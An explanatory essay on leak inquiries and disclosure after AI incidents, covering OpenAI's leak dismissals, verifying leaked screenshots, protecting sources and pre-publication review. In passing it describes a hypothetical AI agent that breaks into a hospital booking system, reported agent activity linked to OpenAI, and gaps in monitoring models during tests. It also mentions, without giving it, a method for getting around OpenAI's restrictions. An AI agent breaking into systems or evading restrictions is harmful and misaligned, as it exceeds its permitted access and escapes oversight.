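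A fairer inquiry would start with the leaked fact and list everyone who had access to it, from the chief scientist down. It would treat critics and loyalists alike and would not examine messages to regulators or personal lawyers. Suspects would receive the allegation in writing and have a chance to answer it, and then someone they had not criticised would decide what to do. OpenAI's inquiry started with a specific story, and the security team questioned people other than the three. But if the three's accounts are right, they never got a written allegation to answer, and the head of safety, whose department Korbak had been criticising, told him he had lost his job.

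An executive can misuse a leak inquiry, as happened at Barclays. In 2016 its chief executive, Jes Staley, tried to find out who had written an anonymous letter criticising a senior employee he had recruited. British regulators fined him £642,430 in 2018 because he had a conflict of interest and should have left the matter to others.

OpenAI has faced a similar accusation before. In April 2024 it dismissed two researchers for alleged leaking, as Woo and Palazzolo reported at the time in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. One of the researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner, says he had sent the board a memo about the company's poor security after a serious incident, and that OpenAI then looked for a reason to dismiss him. He says the document he shared with three outside researchers was a harmless brainstorming paper. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI #8* that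 this is only Aschenbrenner's side.

Aschenbrenner at least knew which document OpenAI was complaining about, and he could defend himself in public. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's explanation made the company look worse. This may tempt a company to give less detail, but then its remaining staff can't tell which conversations are safe and may avoid all of them.

### Working with leaked material

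The invented developer whose AI agent broke into a hospital's booking system says it discovered the break-in on May 8. An investigator then receives an anonymous screenshot of a staff message, dated May 5, in which an engineer describes the agent entering the hospital's system. If the screenshot is genuine, the developer knew three days earlier than it says and left a working staff password at risk.

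The investigator should first ask whether anyone needs the information immediately. Here nobody does, because the hospital has already replaced the password, so the investigator has time to check the screenshot. If the screenshot had shown a second password that still worked, the investigator should have warned the hospital at once, even without knowing whether the message was real. The hospital can change a password in minutes, and the warning needn't mention the source.

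Next, the investigator has to authenticate the message. Anyone can fake a screenshot, so it helps to get the original file and compare its details with independent records, such as the hospital's server logs. If the message gives the exact minute of the break-in and the logs match, the message probably came from someone who could see what the agent did. But a genuine message can still mislead, because the engineer might have explained in the next one that the first was about a practice system.

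An investigator's efforts to verify a leak can expose its source. In 2017, the news site The Intercept showed the US government a copy of a leaked intelligence report to confirm that it was real. Creases suggested that somebody had printed it, and records showed that only six people had. One of them, Reality Winner, had emailed the site from her work computer, and she was sentenced to more than five years in prison. Companies can also plant small differences in copies of a document to identify whoever leaks it, so even an exact quotation may expose the source. An investigator should paraphrase, keep the file off the company's computers and tell as few people as possible where it came from.

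Investigators should be careful about promising anonymity. California's shield law lets journalists refuse to name their sources without being held in contempt of court, but it may not cover a researcher at a safety non-profit, and the United States has no federal equivalent.

An investigator bound by a confidentiality agreement has to keep a leaked screenshot separate from material the company supplied. Otherwise the company may say that the investigator published something it supplied in confidence, and readers won't know which findings depend on an anonymous source. The investigator could record when and how the screenshot arrived, store it separately and give it to a colleague who has not signed the agreement.

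Sometimes the investigator can obtain the same evidence officially. Asking for "the May 5 message" would reveal the leak, but asking for all staff messages about the agent from May 1 to May 8 might not. If the company supplies the message, the investigator can quote it under the agreed terms and no longer needs the leaked copy. If the company omits only that message, the omission is also worth investigating.

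Finally, the company should have a chance to respond before publication. The investigator can describe the claim without handing over the document: "We have evidence that staff knew about the break-in on May 5. Is that correct?" A day or two is enough for a simple question, though the company may need longer if it has to search its records. The investigator shouldn't treat silence as confirmation.

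### Whether OpenAI should have seen the wiki report first

Outlook Business reported OpenAI's complaint that Reuters and the wiki report's authors refused to let it see the findings before publication. The company said it couldn't respond meaningfully to a report it had not reviewed. The authors' reasons are not public.

Showing OpenAI the report would have helped with accuracy, because the evidence linking the posts to OpenAI was circumstantial. Anyone could have chosen the usernames, and much of the traffic came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses, as do many others. The visits from OpenAI's network strengthened the case, but employees might have been investigating someone else's agents. A mistake would have damaged OpenAI unfairly and let the agents' real owner escape attention. OpenAI might also have spotted details that were dangerous to publish, such as a working method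 for getting around its restrictions.

There were also good reasons not to give OpenAI an advance copy. The authors had found the posts on a public website and had promised OpenAI nothing, unlike METR, which receives confidential information and shows companies a draft. If OpenAI had seen the draft, it could have published its own version first or pressured the authors. Reuters also had to protect the people who had talked about OpenAI's internal disputes, and a full draft might have contained clues to their identities.

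OpenAI could have done more than it suggested. Reuters had evidently told the company about the report's main claims, because the company disputed two of them before publication. OpenAI also had records of what its agents had done, which were better evidence than anything in the report. It acknowledged the incident the day after publication.

The refusal was therefore reasonable, but the authors could have done more, at little risk, to help OpenAI catch mistakes. They could have sent it a list of factual claims a day or two ahead, with the dates, some usernames and the network addresses behind the visits. OpenAI could have checked those against its records without seeing the rest of the report or learning anything about Reuters' sources.

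### How a leak changes the timetable

Once a journalist has the story, a company can no longer keep the incident private and can only decide how much to add. The request for comment may be its last chance to reach affected parties before they read the news, so it should contact them before working on its public statement.

A listed company may have even less choice. Under Nasdaq's rules, which now apply to Anthropic, a company may have to make a clear public announcement when rumours or unusual trading suggest that important news has leaked.

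Leaks are most likely to speed up disclosure of what staff knew. Companies seldom volunteer this information, and OpenAI kept it out of METR and Redwood's investigation. Casar's October letter, citing The New York Times, says two employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could ship on time. OpenAI did not mention these warnings when it wrote to Casar on August 31.

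A leak can also force a company to speak before it is ready. In an interim statement, the company can confirm some of the leaked claims and say it is still checking others. Executives may be tempted to deny the whole story because one detail is wrong. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called The Information's article on Astra "confused", though he also warned of an industry race towards models that nobody can monitor. Readers could tell that he shared the article's worry, but not which parts of the article he thought were wrong.

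One leaked fact doesn't make the others safe to publish. In the hospital example, the police had asked the developer to keep the hospital's involvement secret until May 23. If a newspaper named the hospital on May 12, the developer would have little reason to keep refusing to confirm it, and should ask the police to lift the request. But it should still withhold the patients' names, and it should not explain how the flaw worked until the software's maker had fixed it.
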